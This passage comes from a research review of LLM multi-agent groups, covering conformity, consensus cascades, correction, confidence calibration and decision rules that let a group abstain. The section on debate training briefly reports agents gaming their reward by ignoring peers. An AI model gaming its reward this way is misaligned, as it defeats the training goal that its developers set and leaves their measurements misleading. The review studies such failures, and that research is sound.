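Agents in these simulations could also adopt a claim after refusing it. The researchers placed 30 agents on a network, made a few of them believers, and gave the others a new chance to adopt the claim at each of 15 steps. An agent with a 10% chance of adopting it at each step would have a 79% chance of doing so by the end. For moderately plausible claims, runs with identical starting conditions sometimes ended with nearly all agents adopting the claim and sometimes with very few.

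*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used a similar rule for sharing political posts. An agent that declined to share a post had to decide again whenever more of its contacts shared it. The paper also found that thresholds measured in a small group do not apply to a large one. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28–34% of them had done so, depending on the post. With 152 contacts, 8–12% was enough. The researchers used one small model for the agents and told it to maximize engagement, so sharing a post doesn't mean that the model accepted its message.

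### Why consensus is harder to remove than to establish

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether a consensus lasts once the pressure behind it is gone. They made some agents permanent believers in the claim, raised their share of the group from zero to 40%, and then lowered it back to zero. The other agents could adopt or abandon the claim at each step. Once the group had reached full adoption, it stayed there even with no permanent believers left.

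This happens because an agent deciding whether to keep a belief faces a different situation from one deciding whether to adopt it. At the start, an agent sees few endorsements and has no belief to defend. After consensus, it reads in its prompt that it currently believes the claim and that all its peers still accept it. It then almost never abandons the claim, so no agent gives the others a reason to reconsider.

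The gap between the two situations was largest for implausible claims. Agents needed the most pressure to adopt these claims, but once adopted, they lasted as well as the others. With Mistral, a plausible claim showed no gap because the agents adopted it with almost no pressure.

"Harder to remove" describes only what happened when the researchers withdrew support for the claim. They never gave the agents evidence against it, which might have worked where withdrawing support did not. The claims were forecasts that nobody could check at the time, and the results come from two small models in groups of 30.

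### Agents that agree more than people do

A comparison with real discussions suggests that groups of language models reach agreement more often than human groups do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 online discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which participants see four cards and must pick the ones to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. The right choice is every vowel and every odd number, but many people get it wrong.

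Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. Shao instructed the agent to defend this answer because the model would otherwise have solved the puzzle much more often than people do. In each round, an agent could post a message or pass. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either its ordinary chat mode or its reasoning mode.

| | People | Chat agents | Reasoning agents |
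|---|---|---|---|
| Members who never posted | 20.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Full consensus, 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Agreed on the right answer, all 100 groups | 11.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer, all 100 groups | 13.0% | 32.0% | 12.0% |
| Agreed on the right answer, reworded task | not tested | 36.7% | 24.7% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer, reworded task | not tested | 43.3% | 74.0% |

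The 45 groups in which everyone spoke give the fairest comparison. In the full set, the human figures include the last recorded answers of people who never took part, which makes consensus look rarer than it was. A person who posts nothing may be unsure, bored or certain, so silence isn't the same as abstention.

The reworded version replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", so the agents could not recall the well-known solution. Reasoning agents still agreed in nearly every group, but three quarters of those groups settled on a wrong answer.

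The agents may have reached the same answer independently rather than by persuading one another. When Shao reran the original task with every peer message hidden, reasoning agents still gave identical answers in 91.0% of groups, all of them correct, compared with 100% when they could see messages. The agents were copies of one model that could solve the puzzle, and most dropped the answers they had been told to defend. Shao did not repeat this control on the reworded task, so the wrong consensus there may also have come from copies making the same mistake independently.

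Chat agents reached full consensus in 31.0% of groups when they couldn't see one another's messages and in 87.0% when they could. Consensus on the right answer rose from 26.3% to 55.0% of groups, while consensus on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32.0%. Groups that reached consensus were therefore right about 85% of the time with messages hidden, but only about 63% of the time with messages visible.

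The study covers one puzzle and mainly one model, though groups of Qwen3-14B agents also agreed more often than people did. Shao chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the main results, but a different correction covering 98 groups gave nearly the same gap. The agents had to submit a final answer, so no group could end in doubt. In a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents agreed less than the people did, but with only five groups, this is weak evidence that the pattern depends on the task.

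### When communication makes groups more accurate

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng et al., 2026) reports a more favourable result. Groups of 32 agents answered competition mathematics questions with two options. Each agent had seen the solution to a different practice problem. Over eight rounds, the agents exchanged short messages with their neighbours in a network and answered again. Across 6,400 runs with four models, groups switched from a wrong initial majority to the right answer more often than from a right initial majority to the wrong answer.

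The researchers explained the changes with a formula borrowed from the physics of magnets, which predicts an agent's next answer from its own leaning and the pull of each neighbour. In all four models, neighbours with the right answer pulled somewhat harder than those with the wrong one. Among neighbours that the agent was told it tends to agree with, the advantage was about 11–17%, calculated from the published values. For GPT-4o-mini, nine neighbours with the right answer would roughly balance ten with the wrong one if the agent had no leaning of its own.

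Doubt faded in these groups too. Each agent voted five times per round, so a 3–2 vote indicated doubt and a 5–0 vote conviction. Votes were often split at first but became more one-sided over the rounds. The messages probably contributed, because the prompt told each agent to argue for the answer that had won most of its votes. Its neighbours therefore couldn't tell whether it had voted 3–2 or 5–0.

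Several design choices may have favoured the right answer. El and colleagues kept only the questions on which the agents' answers varied most, so a modest influence could change the outcome. They also told agents to answer by instinct, without any working. A neighbour's message might then contain the only reasoning an agent saw, so some of the improvement could come from more reasoning rather than from combining what different agents knew. The researchers suggest that groups benefit much as a single model does from extra computation.

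The stronger pull of right answers also has two possible explanations. Neighbours with the right answer may have given better reasons, or the receiving agents may already have been inclined towards that answer. The formula does not account for the content of the messages, so it cannot distinguish between them.

### How can both results be true?

The replay and the mathematics experiment conflict less than they seem to, because agreement and accuracy can rise together. In Shao's replay of the original puzzle, average accuracy rose in 61% of chat groups and 85% of reasoning groups. Discussion produced both more right answers and more unanimous mistakes. This is possible because groups that start out divided are neither unanimously right nor unanimously wrong, and some can settle on the right answer while others settle on a wrong one.

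The answer a group settles on seems to depend on whether the model can recognise the correct one. A short argument can expose a mistake in the solution to a mathematics problem, but not in a forecast or a recommendation count. On the reworded card puzzle, the reasoning agents apparently found the same wrong answer convincing. When El and colleagues' groups discussed political statements, which have no correct answer, three of the four models moved to the political right. Discussion may therefore amplify the model's existing leaning, which helps only when the model leans towards the correct answer.

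This can't be the whole explanation. Flint et al. (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction sometimes creates biases that the individual models lack, or reverses their preferences. These effects do not grow steadily with group size. So a model's answers on its own are a poor guide to what a large group of its copies will decide.

The group's answer also depends on what the agents can tell one another. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements: the format must be able to hold the information the group needs, senders must pick out the relevant evidence, and receivers must use it correctly. The song counts fail the first requirement because they have no place for a refusal. A mathematics message can include a reason, which gives a minority with the right answer some chance of winning. However, El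 and colleagues' format still left out how unsure the sender was.

Agents may leave out the evidence that would stop a cascade, even when the format lets them include it. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026), teams of agents tested competing hypotheses and shared their findings. When they could choose what to report, they often left out negative results, which would have ruled out wrong hypotheses. The less the agents reported, the more communication the team needed to eliminate its wrong hypotheses.

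More reasoning did not solve the problem in that experiment, although reasoning models had herded less on songs. Agents that reasoned more tended to converge on whichever test looked most informative, and in one task the average number of different candidates they tried fell from 25.5 to 11.3. Each agent's choice made sense on its own, but together the choices left most of the alternatives untested.

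## Can models resist pressure without ignoring correction?

Models can resist pressure and still accept correction on questions they can work out for themselves. On most others, the remedies researchers have tried make a model less likely to change its position, whether its peers are right or wrong. A model that never changes its position keeps its mistakes as well as its justified doubts. A remedy therefore needs one test in which the peers are wrong and the model should hold its position, and another in which they are right and the model should change it. Nearly all the experiments below ran these tests only on definite answers.

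### How often peers mislead and how often they correct

Qu and colleagues ran both tests on the same four small models they had shown unsure peers. Six scripted peers gave answers without reasons. In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Harmful revision rose from 15.6% with these divided peers to 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Beneficial revision rose from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six gave the right answer.

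These averages combine models that fail in opposite ways:

| Model | Harmful revision, divided peers → all wrong | Beneficial revision, divided peers → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |

Qwen followed almost any unanimous group, while Gemma followed almost none. Gemma would rank as the safest of the four models in a study that tested only peers who were wrong, but it accepted just one correction in twenty.

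The true size of the asymmetry is uncertain. Qu and colleagues point out that the two rates come from different questions, and that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. The comparison condition also contributes, because the right answer already had three votes there and unanimity added only three more, while a wrong answer went from at most one vote to six.

Looking only at questions that the models first got wrong avoids the difference in difficulty. On these questions, the models switched to their peers' unanimous answer 52.7% of the time when it was right and 56.8% of the time when it was wrong. Both figures include runs in which one peer had a title such as "team leader". The second figure is probably too low, because the peers' wrong answer could be the one the model had already given, so it could not switch. The models therefore followed a wrong group at least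 as readily as a right one on these questions.

None of the models could abstain, but the questions a model declines are probably more like the ones it gets wrong than the ones it gets right. If the same pattern holds for declined questions, a model that replaces "I don't know" with its peers' answer adds no judgement of its own and will be right only as often as its peers are.

### Prompts that make models firmer

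Qu and colleagues then tried two common prompts. The first told the model to think step by step in both rounds. When all peers were wrong, harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but when all peers were right, beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7% to 32.5%. The second prompt added a third round in which the model reflected on the conversation and could revise again, which lowered harmful revision to 41.2% and beneficial revision to 33.4%.

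The step-by-step prompt may have entrenched early mistakes, because the model could still see its first-round reasoning when it answered again. When all the peers were right, the share of wrong first answers that the model kept rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. Part of this rise could instead be because reasoning in the first round fixed the easier mistakes and left only harder ones for the peers to correct.

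Reflection mostly sent the model back to its first answer. It undid 47.9% of harmful revisions and 29.8% of beneficial ones. Although it was somewhat selective, Qu and colleagues liken it to a partial reset rather than a check of which answer is correct.

Whether such a prompt is worth using depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with a unanimous group. At these rates, the mistakes the step-by-step prompt prevents outnumber the corrections it blocks if the model is right in more than about 42% of those disagreements. For the reflection prompt, the threshold is about 46%.

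### Resistance and receptivity

Hussain and Nielbo looked for a prompt that helps models resist pressure without making them ignore correction, using their 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. They scored every method on two measures. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when four peers give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when four peers give the right answer. With no intervention, average resistance was 74.9% and average receptivity 59.6% on MMLU exam questions, compared with 17.8% and 94.3% on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts.

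The table shows how many percentage points each of six interventions added or removed.

| Intervention | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate: one peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question distillation: focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
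| Empowered persona: "You are a confident, independent expert" | +4.5 | −9.5 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection: reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration: change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first: work through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

The first five interventions all lowered receptivity. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity for these five and for the case with no intervention, the points lay close to a downward-sloping line on each set of questions. The line accounted for 80–90% of the variation. The slope was also downward within 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU, and within all of them on the other two sets. Even anchored reconsideration, which they had written to improve both measures, fell on the line.

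Their explanation is that a model facing a unanimous group has only its own answer and the group's to go on. An instruction can change which answer the model favours, but it gives the model no information about which is right. At the MMLU rates, reflection helps only if the model is right in more than about two thirds of its disagreements with the group.

In the devil's advocate test, models adopted the majority's wrong answer 7.5 points less often on MMLU and 16 points less often on SimpleQA when one of the four peers gave the right answer. A peer that broke the unanimity with another wrong answer made almost no difference, so the right answer mattered more than the break in unanimity. A peer that replies "I don't know" also breaks unanimity without supplying the right answer, so it might do little to protect a model that initially answered correctly, but Hussain and Nielbo did not test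 this.

### When reasoning improves both

Reasoning first was the only intervention that raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, though neither rise was statistically significant across the whole set. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the 57 MMLU subjects into two groups. In the 20 subjects where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, reasoning first raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the 37 that depend on recalling facts, it changed neither measure by much.

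A derivation helps because it gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the peers. This works only if the model can complete the derivation. Answers to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA can often be derived too, but the models got 37% of the questions right on their own. Reasoning on these questions raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after they had seen the overall pattern, which risks fitting the division to the result. They then gave the written criterion to a rater who knew nothing about the study, and the rater agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. The estimates are still imprecise, and the gain in receptivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

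Qu and colleagues saw no such benefit, although several of their tasks were logic puzzles. Their models were smaller, wrote only a brief rationale and could see their first answer. Hussain and Nielbo allowed about 2,000 tokens for working through the problem, and their prompt did not show the model its earlier answer, so an early mistake was less likely to shape the new derivation. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

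Strong models can also reason themselves into accepting a peer's wrong answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reproduces six such cases. In one, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to say which of two film directors was from the United States. According to its evidence, one was a Hong Kong-born American and the other was born in Connecticut. It chose the director born in Connecticut when answering alone, but switched after a peer named the other. In another case, Kimi K2.6 listed the correct answer, Macaronesia, in its reasoning, then invented the concept of a "primary archipelagic grouping" to justify the peer's answer, the Canary Islands. The paper presents these cases as examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

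A peer's reasoning can also mislead a model. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a single peer. On questions where GPT-4o was easily swayed, the peer's wrong answer persuaded it more often when the peer included a rationale written for that question.

### Separating judgement from stubbornness

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation*, combine the two tests into a single score borrowed from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of right challenges that a model accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. The score is

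*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts right and wrong challenges equally often scores 0, whether it accepts nearly all of them or hardly any. A companion score measures how ready the model is to concede in general.

Applying the formula to the published averages shows which prompts improved judgement:

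| Experiment | Wrong answers corrected (*H*) | Right answers given up (*F*) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, no added prompt | 52.7% | 63.9% | −0.29 |
| Step by step | 32.5% | 36.5% | −0.11 |
| Reflection | 33.4% | 41.2% | −0.21 |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU, no intervention | 59.6% | 25.1% | 0.91 |
| Reflection | 44.3% | 17.2% | 0.80 |
| Subjects with derivable answers, no intervention | 62.9% | 29.3% | 0.87 |
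| Reasoning first | 72.5% | 22.1% | 1.37 |
| Subjects that depend on recall, no intervention | 57.9% | 23.7% | 0.92 |
| Reasoning first | 56.7% | 22.9% | 0.91 |

Only reasoning on derivable subjects made a large difference. The scores are rough because they come from averages over several models and because *H* and *F* concern different questions, so comparisons within an experiment are safer than comparisons between the two experiments.

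Basta and colleagues used the score to test seven models with simulated users who challenged right and wrong answers in the same way. Only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro discriminated well between the two. The models were also told to change an answer only when a re-check or checkable evidence supported the change. This instruction mainly affected how readily they conceded, and it improved discrimination in only one model. This agrees with the result for anchored reconsideration, although the pressure came from users instead of peers. The GPT-6 result suggests that newer models may do better than the open-weight models used in the peer experiments.

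Basta and colleagues recorded hedges and refusals separately and did not count them as concessions, so a model that switched from a right answer to "I don't know" would count as having resisted. They tested only questions that a model had consistently answered the same way, so they did not test whether a user could talk a model out of an initial abstention.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

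If peers reported their doubts accurately, a model could defer to the peers who are likely to be right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trains Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for this in two stages. In each debate, five copies of one model exchange answers, reasoning and confidence scores from 0 to 10.

The first stage teaches a model to state its confidence accurately. The reward is log *w* for a right answer and log(1 − *w*) for a wrong one, where *w* is the model's confidence score converted to a fraction, so a confident mistake receives the lowest reward. The average reward is highest when *w* equals the model's real chance of being right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.67 if it reports 60% and −0.98 if it reports 90%.

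In the second stage, the model reads other agents' answers and scores before revising its own. It earns rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence, so it benefits from learning whose scores to trust. At first, agents exploited this reward by ignoring one another and printing only a final answer, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This keeps agents referring to their peers, but an agent can write "I agree" without considering its peers' answers.

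The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. In a simple model of debate, each agent adds up its peers' answers and shifts its belief towards the totals. The expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round if every answer counts equally, but rises if answers are weighted by confidence and confident answers are more often right. For example, if three of five agents are right with a confidence of 0.8 and two are wrong with a confidence of 0.4, the right answer has 60% of the votes but 75% of the total confidence. The proof assumes that confidence tracks accuracy, which the training is meant to achieve.

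The average accuracies below, calculated from the published results, cover six sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied first answers, trained for right answers only | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied first answers, trained for right answers and confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

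With confidence training, debate went from doing worse than voting to doing slightly better. The last two rows isolate the effect of the reward for accurate confidence, which added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama. When trained and untrained Qwen agents started from the same first answers, the trained ones corrected more mistakes and also kept more of their right answers, so the training did more than make them less likely to change their answers.

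Calibration improved but remained imperfect. On a set of hard questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 26 to 17 points for Llama and from 22 to 15 points for Qwen.

The agents always gave a definite answer with their score, and the researchers did not test abstention. The rewards might even discourage it, because a wrong guess with near-zero confidence loses almost nothing, while a right one earns a reward that "I don't know" never can. Agents trained this way would tend to express doubt as a low score. A designer could treat low-scoring answers as abstentions, but a gap of 15 points would put many of them on the wrong side of the answer threshold.

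### When calibration makes little difference

Calibration helped less in an earlier experiment. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. They corrected each model's stated confidence, or the probability it assigned to its answer, with a formula fitted to separate questions, without retraining the models. They prompted the models to pay special attention to each other's confidence scores.

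Sharing confidence usually helped. On MMLU questions, for example, accuracy for the GPT-4o-mini and Llama pair rose from 78.3% without confidence scores to 83.1% with calibrated stated confidence. But uncalibrated stated confidence did almost as well, at 82.9%. Lin and Hooi conclude that switching calibration off "does not consistently degrade performance".

The results depended on the correction method. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to the scores, beat uncorrected scores in 12 of 16 comparisons. Its average gain across all 16 was 1.4 points. Histogram binning, which sorts scores into bands and replaces each score with its band's past accuracy, did worse than no correction in 11 of the 16.

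Smooth rescaling is mainly useful for making two models' scores comparable. It normally leaves the order of each model's own scores unchanged, so it can't reveal which of that model's answers are doubtful. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU and one of them was right, the right one had the higher raw probability 61% of the time in the first round but only 27% after a round of debate. With Platt scaling, the figures were 67% and 57%.

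*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changed how agents produce and use confidence, whereas Lin and Hooi changed only the numbers that agents read, which partly reconciles the two results. Lin and Hooi also let the more confident model decide the final answer, so some of their gain came from that rule rather than from better revision. They too studied only definite answers, so their results don't show whether a calibrated score would help a model decide when to keep abstaining.

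### Who the peers appear to be

A model's resistance also depends on how its peers are labeled, even when the labels are unrelated to the question. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested 12 open-weight models on questions that each had answered correctly alone. Seven peers then gave the same wrong answer, though in some runs one of the seven gave the right answer instead. The prompt presented the peers as members of the model's own group or another group, using three divisions: Group Blue and Group Green, AI systems and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three divisions.

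| Who gave the wrong answer | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Own group, with one right peer from the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group, with one right peer from the own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |

Even meaningless colour labels affected how often models followed their peers. Models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it shared their colour and 4.2% of the time when it had the other colour. However, they followed human peers about as often as peers with no label.

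A correct answer from an outsider made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. A correct answer from a member of the majority's group made no clear difference, unlike the correct dissenter in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment. In a system that combines models from several companies, an agent that points out an error may therefore make the others more likely to repeat it if the prompt marks that agent as an outsider.

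Reasoning before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers and removed most of the effect of the labels. On average, conformity to a unanimous majority from either group no longer differed significantly from conformity to unlabelled peers, though small differences remained for the colour labels. One correct peer from the model's own group still helped it resist a wrong majority from the other group.

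The peers were wrong in every run, so the experiment measures how well models resist wrong answers but not whether they accept correct ones. Models that discount another group's mistakes may discount its corrections too. Reasoning may have reduced the influence of all peers, right or wrong, as Qu and colleagues found in their own work. They also found that when peers disagreed, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered beneficial revision.

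The results include no abstentions, but they give designers a reason to leave group labels out of prompts when they want "I don't know" to depend on evidence.

### The option that the tests leave out

The trade-off between resistance and receptivity arises partly because these tests make a model either keep its answer or take its peers', even if it can't tell which is right. Suppose each answer is right half the time and the penalty for a mistake, *L*, is 3. The model should then abstain, but Hussain and Nielbo's measures would count abstaining as a failure to resist if the model had been right, and as a failure to accept correction if it had been wrong.

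If a model starts with "I don't know", prompts that favour its own position would probably make it keep abstaining more often, both when abstaining is justified and when it should have accepted a good answer. Reasoning might help the model tell these cases apart on problems it can solve with more work. It is less promising for obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, which the model can't derive and often has good reason to abstain on. On SimpleQA, reasoning increased resistance only by reducing receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo expect that a search or another tool would improve both measures on such questions by supplying independent evidence that reasoning can't, but they have not tested this.

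## Which decision rules let a group return no answer?

A group can return no answer if its decision rule sets a minimum for the number of answers, the number of matching votes or the level of confidence, or if one agent can withhold the result. Simple plurality votes and confidence-weighted votes have no such minimum, so they produce an answer even when most members abstain. Rules that block wrong answers also block some right ones, so whether they are worth using depends on *L*, the penalty for a mistake.

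### How many agents have to answer?

Suppose each of five agents has an 80% chance of abstaining on a question, independently of the others. If one answer is enough for the group to answer, the group abstains only when all five agents do, which happens 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If at least three agents must answer, the group abstains 94% of the time. The gap widens as the group grows, and a group of 20 would abstain about 1% of the time if one answer is enough, but almost always if more than half must answer. Copies of one model that always abstain together would abstain 80% of the time under either rule.

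The timing of the vote also matters. About half of the abstentions in Pitre and colleagues' debates became answers by the next round. If the same share changed in this example, each agent would abstain 40% of the time after the discussion. The group would then abstain 1% of the time if one answer is enough and 32% of the time if at least three agents must answer.

A software default can prevent a group from returning no answer. The framework in Kaesberg (2024), *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, returns the first agent's answer if a vote is still tied when the rounds run out, so anyone who reads only the result would mistake the deadlock for a decision.

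One remedy is to let agents abstain. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), agents settle bets on real events and must vote YES or NO even when their evidence contains only forecasts and no outcome. A unanimous vote settles the bet automatically, while a 2–1 split triggers escalation. The paper proposes, but has not yet tested, allowing abstentions and escalating if two agents abstain and one votes YES, so that a single vote can't settle the bet.

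A quorum, or minimum number of matching votes, also lets a group return no answer. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) requires 2*f* + 1 matching verdicts, where *f* is the number of faulty agents the system should tolerate. With ten agents and *f* = 2, five verdicts must match. Otherwise the system returns ABORT and records which test failed, so the receiver can tell a missing quorum from other problems. A quorum of five still allows a 5–4 vote, which two faulty agents could have decided, so the paper's proof requires a lead of more than *f* votes. Its working rule accepts a lead of one, which allows more answers but loses the proof's guarantee.

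### What happens to an abstention in a weighted vote?

Weighting votes by confidence reduces the influence of unsure agents, but it doesn't let the group abstain. In *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss a question for up to three rounds and state their confidence. The system converts each confidence into a weight, adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

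| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% to under 100% | 0.8 |
| 80% to under 90% | 0.5 |
| Over 60% to under 80% | 0.3 |
| 60% or less | 0.1 |

One agent that claims certainty therefore outvotes nine that agree on another answer with 60% confidence. In the birthday example, B and C each have 90% confidence, which counts as 0.8, so 3 July gets a total of 1.6. A's "I don't know" doesn't change that total, so the result is the same as if A had not taken part. If the software counted "I don't know" as an answer with low confidence, that answer would get 0.1.

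The rule picks the answer with the highest total, however low that total is. If all three agents had 30% confidence and two of them agreed, their answer would win with a total of 0.2. A designer could instead have the group return no answer when the highest total is below a minimum, such as half the number of agents. The stated confidences would still need to be reliable, and debate tends to inflate them.

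The weights also improved accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues report 79.0% for the weighted vote and 77.1% for a simple majority on 100 StrategyQA questions.

### Requiring more than a majority

A stricter vote threshold can filter out doubtful answers if the agents' errors are independent. Suppose five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a question with two options, and none abstains.

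| Votes needed | Coverage | Right when the group answers | Average score, *L* = 1 | Average score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 68% | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| 4 of 5 | 42% | 79% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 5 of 5 | 9% | 88% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The best voting threshold depends on how likely the leading option is to be right at each split. That probability is 60% for a 3–2 vote, 77% for 4–1 and 88% for 5–0. When *L* = 1, the group should answer if the probability is above 50%, so any majority is enough. When *L* = 3, the cutoff rises to 75%, so the group needs at least four votes.

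Now suppose the agents discuss the question first, and every group adopts the view of its initial majority. Every vote is then unanimous, so a rule that requires five votes out of five accepts every answer, and 68% of those answers are right, as under a simple majority. When *L* = 3, the average score falls back to −0.27. Because groups of language models tend to agree too readily, a vote threshold should be applied to the answers that agents gave before they saw one another's.

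*Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests vote thresholds on separate runs of a single model, with no discussion between runs. The group returned "no consensus" if no answer got enough votes or if the leading answers tied. The table shows how "trust", the paper's term for accuracy on the questions the group answered, changed as the threshold rose.

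| Task | Trust, loose threshold | Trust, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 61% | 88% |
| Longer arithmetic expressions | 48% | 65% |
| Heart notes: pumping strength | 94% | 98% |
| Heart notes: narrowed mitral valve | 85% | 94% |
| Heart notes: leaking mitral valve | 70% | 93% |

The arithmetic groups consisted of 50 runs of Llama 3 70B. For the clinical tasks, runs of the smaller Llama 3 8B extracted facts from 500 notes by heart surgeons and anaesthetists. The researchers describe the loss of coverage as relatively modest.

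They also prove that a higher threshold can never increase the number of right answers. Trust rises only if the higher threshold removes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, and on some questions it removes a larger share of the right ones. Suppose each of five runs has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving the same wrong one. When all five agree, they would be right only 12% of the time. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call such questions deceptive, and show that when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a large enough group will almost always choose it.

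Separate runs of one model share its misconceptions, so a vote threshold removes scattered mistakes much better than mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Keeping every answer that is still plausible

A vote also hides how close each agent came to choosing something else. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use this information to decide when a system can safely act on a debate's result. Their method, Conformal Social Choice, works in four steps:

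1. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question over four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for each option.
2. The system averages the models' probabilities.
3. The system runs the same debate on held-out questions with known answers. It finds a cut-off that the average probability of the right answer reaches on about 95% of them.
4. For a new question, the system keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. It acts if exactly one remains. If several remain, it sends the list to a person, and if none does, a person reviews the whole question.

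To set the cut-off, the system ranks the probabilities that the right answers received on *n* held-out questions, from highest to lowest. For a permitted miss rate *α*, the cut-off is the probability in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 questions and *α* = 5%, this is the 95th highest.

Suppose the cut-off is 20% and the models give these probabilities:

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
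|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 55% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 45% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

All three models would vote for A. But B also reaches the cut-off, so the system sends A and B to a person.

The method guarantees that the list contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, if the new questions resemble the held-out ones and the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance. The models don't need to be calibrated. However, the answers the system acts on can be right less than 95% of the time. Suppose the system acts on 20% of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong, while every longer list contains the right answer. Then 95% of all the lists contain the right answer, but only 75% of the answers the system acts on are right.

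Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the method on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B as the debaters. After the last round, all the models agreed on the same wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. The method flagged 81.9% of these questions by keeping more than one option. It also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 questions where the models had all agreed on the right answer.

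It stopped about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones. If a flagged question scores 0, like an abstention, flagging raises the score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times the credit for a right one. It would therefore lower the score when *L* = 1 and raise it when *L* = 3.

The results varied greatly by subject. The last column below comes from a version that stops the debate as soon as one option remains. The 95% guarantee doesn't apply to this version.

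| Subject | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged | Questions answered automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% |
| Psychology | 91.2% | 43.3% | 54.1% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 87.2% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% |

In law, the method flagged nearly every consensus, including nearly all the wrong ones. The debaters often gave the right answer almost no probability, so the cut-off fell to 0.3% and an average of seven of the ten options remained, too many to help a reviewer much. In psychology and engineering, the method was much better at separating right consensuses from wrong ones.

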